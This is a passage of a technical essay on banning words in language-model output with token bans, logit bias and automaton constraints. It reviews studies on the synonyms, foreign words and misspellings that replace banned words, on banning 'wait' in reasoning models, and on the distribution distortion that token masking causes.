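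In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability of a string fell from −7.72 to −10.60 at the cutoff, which means that a string was about 17 times as likely if it was a single token. With 850 million parameters, it was about 2.7 times as likely. The factor changed little between 340 million and 850 million parameters, but even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, so the factor in a commercial model could be quite different.

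For bans, these factors probably understate the advantage of the single token. The split strings in the experiment were canonical, so the models had been trained on them in that form. A model whose vocabulary includes " goblin" was never trained on " gob" followed by "lin", so banning the usual token should remove nearly all the probability of that exact spelling. The ban does not reduce the probability of the capitalized, plural and punctuated forms, which have their own canonical tokens.

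What remains of the exact spelling depends on how sure the model was of the word. Let $p$ be the probability of the banned token, $q$ the probability of the first piece of another split, and $r$ the probability that the rest follows. The other split had a probability of $qr$ before the ban, and afterwards it has

$$\frac{q\,r}{1-p}$$

If $q$ is 0.0005 and $r$ is 0.9 (both invented values), the split has a probability of 0.045% before the ban. In the earlier bug report, where " goblin" had a probability of 0.40, the ban raises the split's probability only to 0.075%. When a user asks for the singular of "goblins" and $p$ is 0.999, the ban raises it to 45%. Unusual splits should therefore appear mainly where the model has no good alternative to the banned word.

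A banned word built from different tokens looks normal to the reader, and the model can still process it as the same word. When Zheng and colleagues split their prompts into tokens at random, the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance across 20 benchmarks. A model that avoids the ban by writing "goblin" as two tokens can therefore keep writing about goblins.

### Blocking characters instead of tokens

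A regular expression can ban the word exactly, by ruling out its characters however the tokenizer splits them. Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, show how to turn any regular expression into a rule about tokens. They designed the method for formats such as JSON, but it also works for bans.

First, the software turns the rule into a finite-state automaton, a set of states with arrows that show which state each character leads to. It then uses the model's vocabulary to build a second machine that converts tokens into their characters. It combines the two into an automaton that reads tokens but applies the rule to their characters. If the vocabulary contains "foo", "f" and "oo", the combined automaton recognizes "foo" as either one token or two. During generation, the software masks every token that has no arrow from the current state, samples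 from the rest, and follows the arrow for the chosen token.

For a ban on "goblin", the decoder's state only has to record how many of the word's first letters the text currently ends with. The decoder then forbids any token whose characters would complete the word from that state.

| Text so far ends in | Examples of blocked tokens | Examples of allowed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none of the word | " goblin", " goblins" | " gob", " gremlin" |
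| "gob" | "lin", "lins", "ling" | "ble", "let" |
| "gobl" | "in", "ins" | "et", "i" |
| "gobli" | "n", "ns" | any token that doesn't start with "n" or contain "goblin" |

The rule still allows "gobble" and "goblet". Variants don't have to be listed, because plurals contain the same string and a rule that ignores case covers capitals. Banning the em dash took 54 token numbers, but a string rule needs only one character, or three if it includes the en dash and the horizontal bar.

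A ban permits almost everything, so this method needs an arrow for almost every token in each state, which is awkward because vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens. Koo and colleagues speed up such open-ended rules with precomputed masks. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) does the matching beforehand for lists of permitted strings, so finding the mask during generation is a simple lookup. A ban could use the same idea and store the few blocked tokens for each state.

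Another approach is to have the model generate characters instead of tokens. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) gives algorithms that convert a model's token probabilities into character probabilities. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) does this for bytes and finds that the model predicts text about as well as before, although it needs several steps to write what used to be one token. A ban then applies directly to the letters, regardless of how the tokenizer would split the word.

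Another option is to keep the token list and forbid non-canonical splits, which are those the tokenizer itself would not produce. Vieira, Liu and colleagues do this by masking every token that would create such a split. If " goblin" has its own token and that token is banned, the mask also stops the model from writing " gob" and then "lin". They did not test the mask with bans, but it slightly improved how well most of their models predicted new text, so it seems to do no harm by itself.

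### Stopped in the middle of a word

Like the string bans described earlier, all of these methods may stop a word only after its first letters are in the text. Suppose "goblin" is banned and a model writing a story has already produced "gobl". It gives "in" a probability of 98%, "et" 1.2% and "yn" 0.8%. Blocking "in" raises the other two to 60% and 40%, so the model writes either "goblet", which makes no sense in the story, or the misspelling "goblyn".

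In *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues found this sort of respelling in a harder test. They asked Mistral 7B, a small open model, to write short texts without a particular vowel, and blocked every token that would add it. With "i" banned, the model's instructions for tying a tie gave lengths in "unches" and called the tie a "necktube". With "o" banned, one end of the tie was "anchered". With "a" banned, the model wrote a history of artificial intelligence that included Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones.

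Human raters scored how well texts written under a vowel ban kept to the spirit of the rule, from 1 for tricks such as dropping letters or replacing them with Cyrillic look-alikes to 3 for a proper choice of words. The average score was 2.32. A vowel ban affects every few words, so a ban on one word should lead to these tricks far less often. But a rule about characters blocks only the characters it lists, so "goblin" spelled with a Cyrillic "о" would still pass.

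Exceptions to a ban can make the problem worse. A rule that forbids "oh" but permits "Ohio" has to allow the letters "Oh", because they could become either word. It then has to block the comma or space that would end "oh", so the model must add more letters even if Ohio is irrelevant to the subject.

How often a model gets stuck partway through a banned word depends on the tokenizer. If " goblin" is one token, the automaton blocks it before any of its letters appear in the text, and the model writes "gob" only when the sampler happens to choose that piece. In that case, a complete list of token variants would work almost as well as the automaton. If the tokenizer normally splits the word into " gob" and "lin", the ban doesn't block the first piece. The model then starts the word at least as often as it did before the ban, and the automaton stops it halfway each time.

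## What does the model write in place of a banned word?

If a ban covers every spelling of a word and blocks it before the first letter, the sampler draws from the remaining tokens instead. The result is often a synonym, another form of the same word or a longer phrase with the same meaning. Researchers have seen this in machine translation, in filters for offensive language and, most thoroughly, in reasoning models banned from writing "wait".

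### Why a synonym usually comes next

When a model is about to write a banned word, the preceding text has largely settled what the next word should mean, and several words usually fit that meaning. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, point out that different words for one concept, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a limited amount of probability. They were studying multiple-choice tests, where a correct answer can score too low because some of its probability has gone to another wording. Banning one wording raises the probability of the others.

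How much of the meaning survives depends on how strongly the context calls for it. Let $m$ be the probability that the next word expresses a certain meaning, and $s$ the share of that probability that belongs to banned words. The banned mass is then $ms$, and after the ban the meaning has the probability

$$m' = \frac{m(1-s)}{1-ms}$$

After "The ball flew straight at his head, so he", the next word almost has to be a verb for getting out of the way. A bug report doesn't need a creature metaphor, because plenty of other words would do. For two invented cases like these, the table gives the probability that the model still expresses the same meaning after the word is banned.

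| Share of the meaning's probability that the ban covers | Nearly required meaning (95% before) | Optional meaning (30% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 18% |
| 80% | 79% | 8% |
| 95% | 49% | 2% |

A ban on "dodged" therefore produces "ducked" or "avoided", while a ban on most of the words for creatures removes most of the creatures. The formula probably overstates how well bans work, because it covers only one step. A model that can't write "dodged" might write "got", which doesn't mean "dodged" by itself, and continue with "out of the way".

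*ParaBank* (2019) uses this effect to build a large collection of paraphrases. A translation system produces the sentences under rules about which words must or must not appear. If the first version of a sentence is "He dodged the ball" and the system may not use "dodge" again, it should produce something like "He avoided the ball". Paraphrasing calls for this kind of substitution, but it fixes an unwanted habit only if the problem was the word rather than its meaning. A reader tired of "delve" will accept "explore", while a reader tired of goblins will object to trolls for the same reason.

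In the earlier bug report, when "goblin" was banned, the model mostly wrote "gremlin" instead. Such a ban would also have missed "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", which OpenAI found in its training data. Outside developers can't search that data, and few of them would have thought to ban "pigeon". Banning every animal word would not solve the problem either, because most of the model's uses of "frog" were legitimate.

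### Related forms in machine translation

Translation researchers worked on forbidden words before chatbots made word habits a popular complaint. Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, compared three ways to keep chosen words out of translations from English into Czech:

- Beam filtering works with a decoder that keeps several candidate translations at once, and drops any candidate that contains a forbidden word.
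- A score penalty subtracts a fixed number from the logit of a forbidden word, as a logit bias does.
- Learned constraints put the forbidden words in the model's input, after the English sentence, and train the model to avoid them.

In one test, the researchers penalized the words of the model's first translation, except very common ones, so that the second translation would be a paraphrase. With a small penalty, the model replaced about a tenth of the words, and translation quality held steady or rose slightly. As the penalty increased, more words disappeared and quality fell, since a language has only so many synonyms for any one sentence and a long ban list uses them up. At the highest setting, 30% of the penalized words still appeared, and the translations overlapped far less with those of human translators.

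The second test was closer to correcting a text. The researchers forbade every word in the model's translation that did not appear in a human reference translation. The model with learned constraints repeated only 9% of the forbidden words in exactly the same form. But when the researchers reduced all words to their dictionary forms, the share rose to 34%, so another 25% of the forbidden words had come back in a different form.

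One example is a sentence about Michael Jackson's former bodyguard. With "bodyguard" forbidden, the model wrote *osobní strážce* ("personal guard"), and it replaced *média* with another Czech term for the media. But it avoided *tvrdil* ("claimed") only by changing the tense to *tvrdí* ("claims"), and it used the forbidden verb *rozzuřit* ("enrage") anyway. In another sentence, the model used four of the eight forbidden words with different endings and spelled *diskusi* ("discussion") as *diskuzi*, an accepted variant. In a third, it put an opening quotation mark before the forbidden word, which made the tokenizer split the word into pieces that didn't match the ones on the list.

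Jon and colleagues trained a model on the stems of forbidden words instead of complete words, hoping that it would learn to avoid every form, but by their figures this made the results slightly worse. Counting all forms, 39% of the forbidden words still appeared, up from 34%. Translation quality also fell, from 38.5 to 36.9 on a 100-point scale that measures overlap with the reference translation. They report partial success because the gap between the exact-form and all-forms counts shrank from 25 percentage points to 17, but it shrank because more forbidden words appeared unchanged (22%, up from 9%).

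These numbers don't transfer directly to a token ban on a chatbot. The model with learned constraints read the forbidden words as input and could ignore them, whereas a hard ban would have blocked those exact forms. Czech also has many more word endings than English, which gives a model more ways around a ban, though a list can miss English plurals and verb endings too.

### Offensive text without the offensive words

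In translation, the source sentence fixes the meaning, whereas filters for offensive language show what happens when a model continues a text freely and the unwanted content can take many forms. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected about 100,000 sentence openings from the web and had language models complete them. An automatic classifier scored each continuation for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect likely to drive people out of a discussion. The researchers then tried several ways to clean up the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including a token ban on a public list of profanity and slurs.

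The ban made little difference. For toxic openings, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 88% to 81%. For harmless openings, it fell from 48% to 43%. Training GPT-2 further on non-toxic text instead lowered the figures to 59% and 23%. A milder method shifted every token's logit according to a learned estimate of how strongly that token is associated with toxic text. It did about as well as the ban on toxic openings (80%) and slightly better on harmless ones (39%).

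The ban may have had even less effect than these figures suggest. Gehman and colleagues note that classifiers of this kind rely heavily on swearwords, so removing the swearwords should lower a text's score even if the sentiment stays the same. They also identified 327 openings from which every model they tested, including the cleaned-up versions, produced at least one highly toxic continuation. Many were already toxic. Others looked innocent but ended in an opening quotation mark or partway through a set phrase, such as "full of", which greatly narrows the likely next words.

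*Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024) later added a list of banned words to another decoding method that steers Llama 2 away from toxic text. On a difficult selection of the same openings, the rate of toxic output fell from 94% to 50% with the weakest steering and from 45% to 8% with the strongest. The effect was much larger than in GPT-2, although the model, the openings and the accompanying method all differ. The text also became roughly two and a half times as hard for a language model to predict, a sign of lost fluency. The paper nevertheless calls banned-word lists inadequate, because people can express a prejudice entirely in neutral words.

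Toxicity is harder for a word filter to remove than many ordinary word habits, because it is a matter of content and those habits are only a matter of wording. But the goblin habit is also partly about content, since the complaint is about whimsical creatures in serious answers and "goblin" is only the most common example.

### Reasoning without "wait"

Banning habitual words has been tested most thoroughly on reasoning models. Open reasoning models frequently write "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" in their working, often just before they recheck a step or try another approach. Many of these checks are redundant, and every extra token adds time and expense, so several groups have banned the words to see whether the models would stop checking and whether their answers would get worse.

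Wang and colleagues call their version NoWait. They ran QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, 32 times on the problems of AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition for American high school students. They then chose 17 keywords from the most frequent words in its working, including "wait", "but", "however", "check", "maybe" and "again". They gave every matching token a large negative logit, without retraining the model or changing the prompt. The table shows a selection of their results, including some of the worst.

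| Model | Test | Accuracy without ban | Accuracy with ban | Average tokens without ban | Average tokens with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.67% | 68.00% | 15,240 | 10,548 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 59.33% | 62.67% | 16,257 | 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.67% | 64.44% | 14,987 | 12,930 |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | 78.00% | 61.33% | 14,765 | 12,104 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 34.67% | 26.67% | 7,755 | 7,247 |
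| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | EMMA-mini | 34.75% | 27.50% | 5,734 | 2,269 |

The ban shortened QwQ-32B's reasoning by 31% without lowering its accuracy. Accuracy rose by 1.33 percentage points, which is too small to count as an improvement because it amounts to two more correct answers out of 150 (30 competition problems, each run five times). The researchers also chose the banned words from this model's work on the same problems, which may have made its results look slightly better.

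Kimi-VL, which handles both images and text, lost more than seven points on EMMA-mini, a test of reasoning about the two together. Its written reasoning shrank by 60%, so the ban seems to have removed useful steps along with redundant ones. Qwen3-14B lost almost 17 points, which Wang and colleagues attribute to distillation. Its developers trained it on a stronger model's written reasoning, whereas QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B learned through reinforcement learning on problems. Wang and colleagues think distilled models depend on the form of the reasoning they copied, and that removing familiar words disrupts it. The smaller distilled Qwen3 models lost 13 to 15 points on the same test as Qwen3-14B, which fits this explanation. Size could also play a part, because all the distilled models they tested are smaller than the 32-billion-parameter models whose scores held up.

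### The replacements in the models' own working

In one sample output from Wang and colleagues, the image model QvQ-72B described a video of a pendulum experiment. The ban list included "any", "another" and "other". The model wrote the Chinese words for "any" and "another" in the middle of English sentences, and later wrote "otros factors", using the Spanish word for "other". Those meanings fit the context, but English had no equally good word left, so the next most likely tokens came from other languages.

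The second sample is an algebra problem that Qwen3-32B solved under the ban. After reaching the answer, it wrote "Hold on, before finalizing answer" and substituted its values into both equations. "Hold on" means the same as "wait" but wasn't on the list. The model then wrote "BUT hold on" and, under the heading "ALTERNATIVE APPROACH", solved the problem again by a different method. The banned words "but" and "alternative" reappeared in capitals, as in the cases of incomplete token lists described earlier. The model could also still write that it had "verified" its answer, because "verified" does not contain the banned string "verify".

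In this sample, the ban removed some of the redundant working and left some in place. The model's original working was considerably longer and went through essentially the same algebra five times. The version under the ban still contains a complete second solution to a problem that the model had already solved and checked. The sample therefore only partly supports the claim for which Wang and colleagues present it, that the ban leaves necessary checks in place and removes the rest.

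### How one "wait" leads to the next

If the model can write "hold on" in place of a banned word, it isn't obvious why the ban should shorten its reasoning. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer a likely explanation in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*. They examined 6,023 answers from a small distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and found that words such as "wait", "but" and "maybe" appeared an average of 106 times per answer. Wrong answers contained twice as many of these words as correct ones. That alone doesn't show that the words cause errors, since harder problems would produce more of both.

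They also inserted a single "wait" into each of 100 answers that had contained none, and measured the model's probabilities over the next 20 positions. The probability of another "wait" rose a hundredfold. The starting probability was presumably very low in these answers, but the direction of the effect is clear. Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so each "wait" makes another more likely. A ban prevents the first one, and even if the model sometimes finds a substitute, the substitute may not lead to as many further rounds of checking.

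Ding and colleagues then banned eight expressions in the same model, including "wait", "hold on", "okay" and "however". Over six sets of mathematics problems, the answers became 30.6% shorter, and the average score they report stayed level, at 44.0 compared with 43.9. However, scores fell on four of the six sets, by between 1.5 and 1.7 points, and rose on the other two. A plain average of the six falls from 41.5 to 40.9, a small loss for such a large reduction in length.

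Other researchers have found much more damage. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) measured how much information the model's internal state at each token contains about the correct answer. The measure peaked at certain tokens, many of them words like "wait" and "hmm". Setting the probability of these words to zero made the models significantly worse at mathematics, while banning other tokens had little or no effect. Together with the heavy losses of Wang and colleagues' distilled models, this is good evidence that the words sometimes help the model reason.

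A soft ban might avoid the worst of this. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) blocked "wait" only where the model gave it a low probability, up to about 30%. The idea was that a low-probability "wait" tends to introduce a needless confirmation of something already correct, while a high-probability one more often introduces a real correction. The answers became shorter and accuracy held. Where the rule blocked a useful "wait", other likely tokens could still start the necessary check. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for shortening models' reasoning, describes another approach that adjusts the logits of words that mark a change of direction, without banning them.

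### Does the checking stop?

Shorter answers show that a ban has changed more than the wording, but they don't show whether the model has stopped checking its work. Yu and colleagues studied this question by banning about 30 words that often begin a sentence of reflection, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "alternatively", but also ordinary words such as "I", "we" and "let". They tested two distilled DeepSeek models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on four benchmarks. BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro cover reasoning and knowledge in many fields, AIME 2024 is from an earlier year of the mathematics competition, and GSM8K contains grade-school word problems.

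They also ran two control bans to test whether any ban of this size would have the same effect. One blocked randomly chosen words such as "near", "form" and "total". The other blocked words that the model used about as often as the reflection words. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly at the first attempt.

| Model | Test | No ban | Reflection words | Random words | Equally common words |
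|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0 | 28.5 | 25.7 | 27.5 |
| 1.5B | MMLU-Pro | 7.7 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 15.1 | 10.1 | 7.3 | 10.0 |
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 78.6 | 75.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 |
| 7B | BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7 | 66.0 | 61.5 | 64.9 |
| 7B | MMLU-Pro | 38.7 | 41.5 | 39.0 | 39.4 |
| 7B | AIME 2024 | 21.6 | 23.4 | 20.1 | 20.5 |
| 7B | GSM8K | 91.2 | 89.5 | 88.8 | 88.4 |

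The smaller model lost a third of its accuracy on AIME and three points on GSM8K. The larger one improved on three tests and lost 1.7 points on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to paraphrase, so it can express the same content without the banned words. When they gave the 7B model 16 attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, the ban raised its AIME score from 48.1% to 58.8%.

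In every row, banning the reflection words helped more or hurt less than either control ban. Yu and colleagues conclude that the reflection words play a specific role, but the differences are often small. Banning equally common words also improved the 7B model's results, by about half as much as banning the reflection words on BIG-Bench Hard and about a quarter as much on MMLU-Pro. Some of the gain on those tests may therefore come from disturbing the model's usual wording in almost any way.

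To find out whether the checking had stopped, another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, sorted the answers by whether the model had checked or revised its reasoning along the way, after reaching a result, or not at all. The banned words disappeared under the token ban, but much of the 7B model's checking remained. On GSM8K, almost all the answers that contained a check without the ban still contained one with it. In one answer, the model used none of the banned words when it wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding. Rereading the problem", and then corrected its result from 170 to 350.

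A prompt rule against the same words removed much of the model's checking, which the token ban had mostly left in place, but it didn't remove all of the words as the ban had. On MMLU-Pro, the rule could make "wait" more frequent than it was with no rule. On GSM8K, it left many of the 7B model's answers with no checking.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge model may be biased and that they tested only one family of models. Their ban list also left out "but", "however", "check" and "verify", which made it fairly easy for the model to keep checking. Wang and colleagues blocked all four words, and their sample from Qwen3-32B still contains a full check. This single sample is weak evidence that checking doesn't depend on those words either.

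### Why the accuracy results disagree

Two of these studies got opposite results with the 7B DeepSeek model on AIME 2024. Banning words lowered its accuracy from 34.67% to 26.67% in Wang and colleagues' test, but raised it from 21.6% to 23.4% in Yu and colleagues' test. The different word lists could account for some of this, but the limit on answer length probably matters more. Wang and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens, and without a ban the model used 7,755 on average. Yu and colleagues capped answers at 4,096 tokens, so the model must often have run out of space before it reached a result.

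Under a tight token limit, a ban that shortens the working lets the model finish more often, which can outweigh any harm to the reasoning. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Ding and colleagues found that failures they attributed to excessive reflection or to cut-off answers fell from 86% to 37% under their ban. This effect doesn't explain every result, since Yu and colleagues' smaller model did worse on AIME under the ban despite the tight limit. Still, a higher score after a ban is not by itself evidence that the model reasons better without the words.

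Banning "wait" reduces checking because writing the word tends to lead to more of it. The model can still check its work, and a capable model usually finds another way to begin a check when a problem calls for one. How well models do this seems to vary. The large models trained with reinforcement learning lost little performance in mathematics, while many of the small and distilled ones lost a good deal.

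### From "wait" to "goblin"

None of these experiments banned an ordinary habitual word such as "delve" or "goblin" and counted what replaced it. "Wait" is an unusual word to ban because it comes at the start of a passage, where the next token can determine whether the model spends another 500 tokens on a problem. Banning "delve" should change the verb and little else, because the word normally comes in the middle of a sentence whose content is already fixed.

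"Goblin" falls somewhere in between. The few words before it often determine whether the model uses a metaphor at all. If the model has already written "The bug was a little", a ban on "goblin" will probably just lead it to name some other small, mischievous thing. If the metaphor is still optional, the ban may well lead to a plain description. If one creature makes further creatures more likely, as one "wait" does with the next, the ban could also prevent several later ones that aren't on the list. Ding and colleagues' experiment makes this plausible, but they tested only "wait".

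Habitual constructions are probably harder to remove than single words. The model can replace "not X, but Y" with "less X than Y" or "X is beside the point; what matters is Y", and both keep the contrast that readers find tiresome. A ban can block any wording that someone has thought of, but the number of possible wordings has no clear limit.

Counting a banned word is a poor way to measure a ban's success, because a working ban brings the count to zero whatever the model writes instead. A better test is to generate answers to the same few thousand prompts with and without the ban and compare how often each word appears. The words whose frequency rises most are the replacements. Some will be harmless, like "explore" for "delve", but others will need to be banned too. Each new ban shifts probability to other words, so the comparison has to be repeated after every change to the list of banned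 words.

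## Why can a ban damage the text around it?

A ban takes effect after the model has written the words leading up to the banned one, so the replacement has to fit a sentence built for a different word. This can produce a clumsy phrase, a false name or a foreign word in the middle of an English sentence. A short calculation shows where this damage comes from and how much to expect.

### The ideal output and what a ban produces

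Suppose a developer lets a model write complete answers without a ban, throws away every answer that contains a banned word, and keeps the rest. The remaining answers are clean, and their proportions to one another are still the model's own. If $p(x)$ is the probability the model gives to a whole text $x$, and $Z$ is the probability that a text is clean, each clean text now has the probability

$$p^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{Z}$$

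Suppose we sample whole answers from the model and discard any that contain a banned word. The probability of every remaining answer rises by the same factor, $1/Z$, where $Z$ is the probability that an answer contains no banned word. The resulting distribution is therefore a natural standard for what a ban should produce, but sampling from it this way takes $1/Z$ attempts on average.

A token ban gets there differently. At step $t$ it removes the banned mass $m_t$ and divides the remaining probabilities by $1 - m_t$. Over a whole text, these divisions multiply:

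$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\prod_t (1 - m_t)}$$

A ban raises the probability of some texts more than others. A text keeps roughly its original probability if a banned word was never likely at any point in it, but it becomes ten times as likely if it passes through a point where the banned word had a 90% chance. A ban therefore produces too many texts that lead up to a banned word and then continue with a different one.

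In this invented example, a model explains a software bug under a ban on all words for creatures. It begins with either "The culprit is a sneaky little" or "The error comes from".

| | "The culprit is a sneaky little" | "The error comes from" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the opening | 80% | 20% |
| Continuations with a banned word | 90% | 0% |
| Clean texts, as a share of all texts | 8% | 20% |
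| Share of the ideal output | 29% | 71% |
| Share of the output under a ban | 80% | 20% |

Only 28% of the model's texts contain no banned word, with 8% using the first opening and 20% using the second. An ideal method would keep those proportions, so about 29% of its answers would use the first opening and 71% the second. The ban still produces the first opening 80% of the time, because the opening itself contains no banned word, and the model must then use an ending it had given a low probability. Most answers therefore start the creature metaphor and finish it with different words, although most ideal answers would leave the metaphor out.

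To match the ideal, the sampler would have to multiply the probability of each possible next token $y$ by the chance of a clean text after it:

$$p^*(y \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(y \mid x_{<t})\; c(x_{<t}, y)$$

Here $c$ is the probability that the model, continuing from that point without the ban, never uses a banned word. In the example, $c$ is 0.1 for the first opening and 1 for the second. Computing $c$ exactly requires summing over all possible continuations, which is impossible for all but very short texts. A ban in effect sets $c$ to 1 for every token it allows.

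### How large the distortion can get

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyzed this distortion for the token masks that enforce a grammar. Its example is a grammar for five-digit binary strings that allows every string starting with 1 but only 00000 among those starting with 0. If the model assigns equal probability to all five-digit strings, each of the 17 valid ones should appear 1/17 of the time. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that masking produces 00000 half the time, because the model starts with 0 half the time and the mask then allows only zeros.

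Park and colleagues also tried the grammar on Mixtral, an open model, asking it for a binary string that ends in 1. Without the grammar, about 90% of its strings ended in 1. With the grammar, only 30% did, because a string that began with 0 could no longer end in 1.

Park and colleagues then had Mistral 7B write small programs, 2,000 times per problem, with ordinary masking and with a sampler that gradually learns $c$ from the dead ends it reaches. On one problem, masking produced 12 correct programs and the learning sampler produced 1,588. On another, masking did better, with 363 correct programs to the learning sampler's 69, because the learning sampler was still far from the ideal distribution and masking's distortion happened to favor the most likely answer. They found no strong effect on correctness overall, so a distorted distribution doesn't always mean worse text.

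Generating more answers does not average out the distortion, because every answer comes from the same wrong distribution. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, using a grammar for database test scripts. Generating scripts without the grammar and discarding the invalid ones would have avoided the distortion entirely, but it would have been very slow, because only 2 of the 500 scripts Llama 3.1 8B wrote that way were valid.

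Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, measured the gap as a total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. With Qwen3-8B, it was between 0.17 and 0.68 for small sets of valid JSON texts and reached 0.996 for strings of balanced brackets. They also prove that masking is exact only if $c$ is the same for every allowed token. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves the same condition and shows that the ratio between the highest and lowest values of $c$ limits the distortion at a single step. If all the values are between 97% and 99%, no token's probability is off by more than about 2%.

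Most word bans come much closer to this condition than grammars do. Without constraints, Qwen3-8B wrote a valid string of brackets about once in ten million attempts, whereas most answers don't contain "goblin" even without a ban. The distortion across whole texts also has a simple upper limit. Both $q(x)$ and $p^*(x)$ are at least as large as $p(x)$ for every clean text, so the two distributions overlap by at least $Z$, and their total variation distance is at most $1 - Z$. If a model would use a banned word in 3% of its answers, the ban can distort the overall output by at most 3%. The few answers the ban changes can still be very bad.

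Even grammars often do less harm in practice than the distances suggest. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic problems with answers in formats such as JSON and LaTeX. Asking for the format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, while the masking accounted for a loss of only 1.6. The exception was a commercial model, GPT-5.4 nano. Enforcing the formats lowered its accuracy by an average of 15.9 points, mostly in formats other than JSON, while only asking for them in the prompt caused no such drop.

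In all these tests, the prompt told the model which format to use, so valid continuations were likely from the start. Lee and colleagues excluded masking without such a prompt because it produced incoherent text. A developer who sets a logit bias without mentioning it in the prompt is also restricting the output without a matching instruction, although a ban on a few words blocks far less than a grammar does.

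### A Russian word in an English sentence

*Gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 outputs non-English words when logit_bias is set*, a 2024 thread on OpenAI's forum, contains one of the clearest cases of visible damage. The developer who posted it, xiao.lu, wanted summaries of customer-service chats without the word "online" and gave its tokens a bias of −100. In one chat, an agent offered a phone call or an online chat, and the customer chose the chat. GPT-4o mini summarized this as the customer connecting "via an онлайн chat rather than a phone call", using the Russian word for "online".

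The developer then banned all four common forms of the word, but the model kept switching languages, sometimes to Russian and sometimes to Korean. When "free" was banned, the model wrote the Chinese word for it. Another developer banned "experience" and got its Korean, Chinese and Spanish translations. Both developers said the other OpenAI models they used did not do this, and the second added that those models rephrased the sentence instead.

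The damage in the summary began one word before the ban took effect. The model wrote "an" when "online" was by far the most likely next word, and "an" then ruled out "virtual", "web" and "live". The Russian word "онлайн" has the same meaning as "online" and also starts with a vowel. If "online" had a probability of 99.9% and "онлайн" 0.04% (invented values), the ban would raise "онлайн" to 40%, its share of the remaining 0.1%. In the ideal output, "via an" would be rare because it so seldom leads to text without a banned word, and most summaries would use a phrase such as "by chat".

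A foreign word can rank so high because models don't keep their languages strictly separate. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, looked at the tokens each layer of a distilled DeepSeek model favored while it worked on puzzles in Hindi. Latin letters dominated in almost all the layers, and Hindi's own script appeared only in the last few. If a model settles on a word's meaning before its language, translations of that word should be among the next most likely tokens. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o mini works this way, and even if it does, that wouldn't explain why the larger models were unaffected.

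Instructions did not solve the problem either. The foreign words remained when xiao.lu demanded English in various ways. When told to identify the language in use and reply only in that language, the model wrote the entire summary in Spanish.

### The cost of forcing one language

A developer who wants to remove stray foreign words might ban every token of the other language. Researchers have done this to reasoning models, which often mix languages in their working. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics problems in Chinese to QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of the Alibaba model in the "wait" experiments. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 problems, when they blocked English tokens.

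The model's own switches from Chinese to English suggest that a ban on English can damage the surrounding text by removing words for which the model has no equally good substitute. Writing in Chinese, it used the English "undefined" for division by zero. One Chinese candidate can also mean "meaningless", the other can mean "not yet defined", and each takes two tokens where the English word takes one. The model also used English for technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity".

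On fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, the same ban raised accuracy. Li and colleagues think the model is better at these questions in Chinese but switches to English out of habit. If so, the ban removed a habit that hurt accuracy on these questions but helped in the other test.

Wang, Lange and colleagues found a similar split when they restricted three distilled DeepSeek models to one script while solving logic puzzles. For puzzles in English, French and Chinese, requiring the language's own script made little difference, but requiring a different script lowered accuracy. For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, the native script gave the worst results and Latin letters improved them. In Hindi, switching to Latin letters raised accuracy by at least 44% and in one case more than doubled it.

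The number of banned tokens is therefore a poor guide to the damage. A restriction to Latin letters blocks a large part of the vocabulary but barely affects a model reasoning in English, because it would rarely have used those tokens. In Li and colleagues' test, the unrestricted model mixed languages in only 0.6% of its answers to English prompts, but in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese prompts. Under the $1 - Z$ limit, a ban on the other language could distort the English answers very little and the Chinese answers a great deal.

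These experiments do not show how much of the lost accuracy comes from the step-by-step distortion. Some of it must come from losing useful words, which even perfect sampling would not restore. Li and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 also lost some performance when its developers trained it with a reward for keeping to one language, without using a mask.

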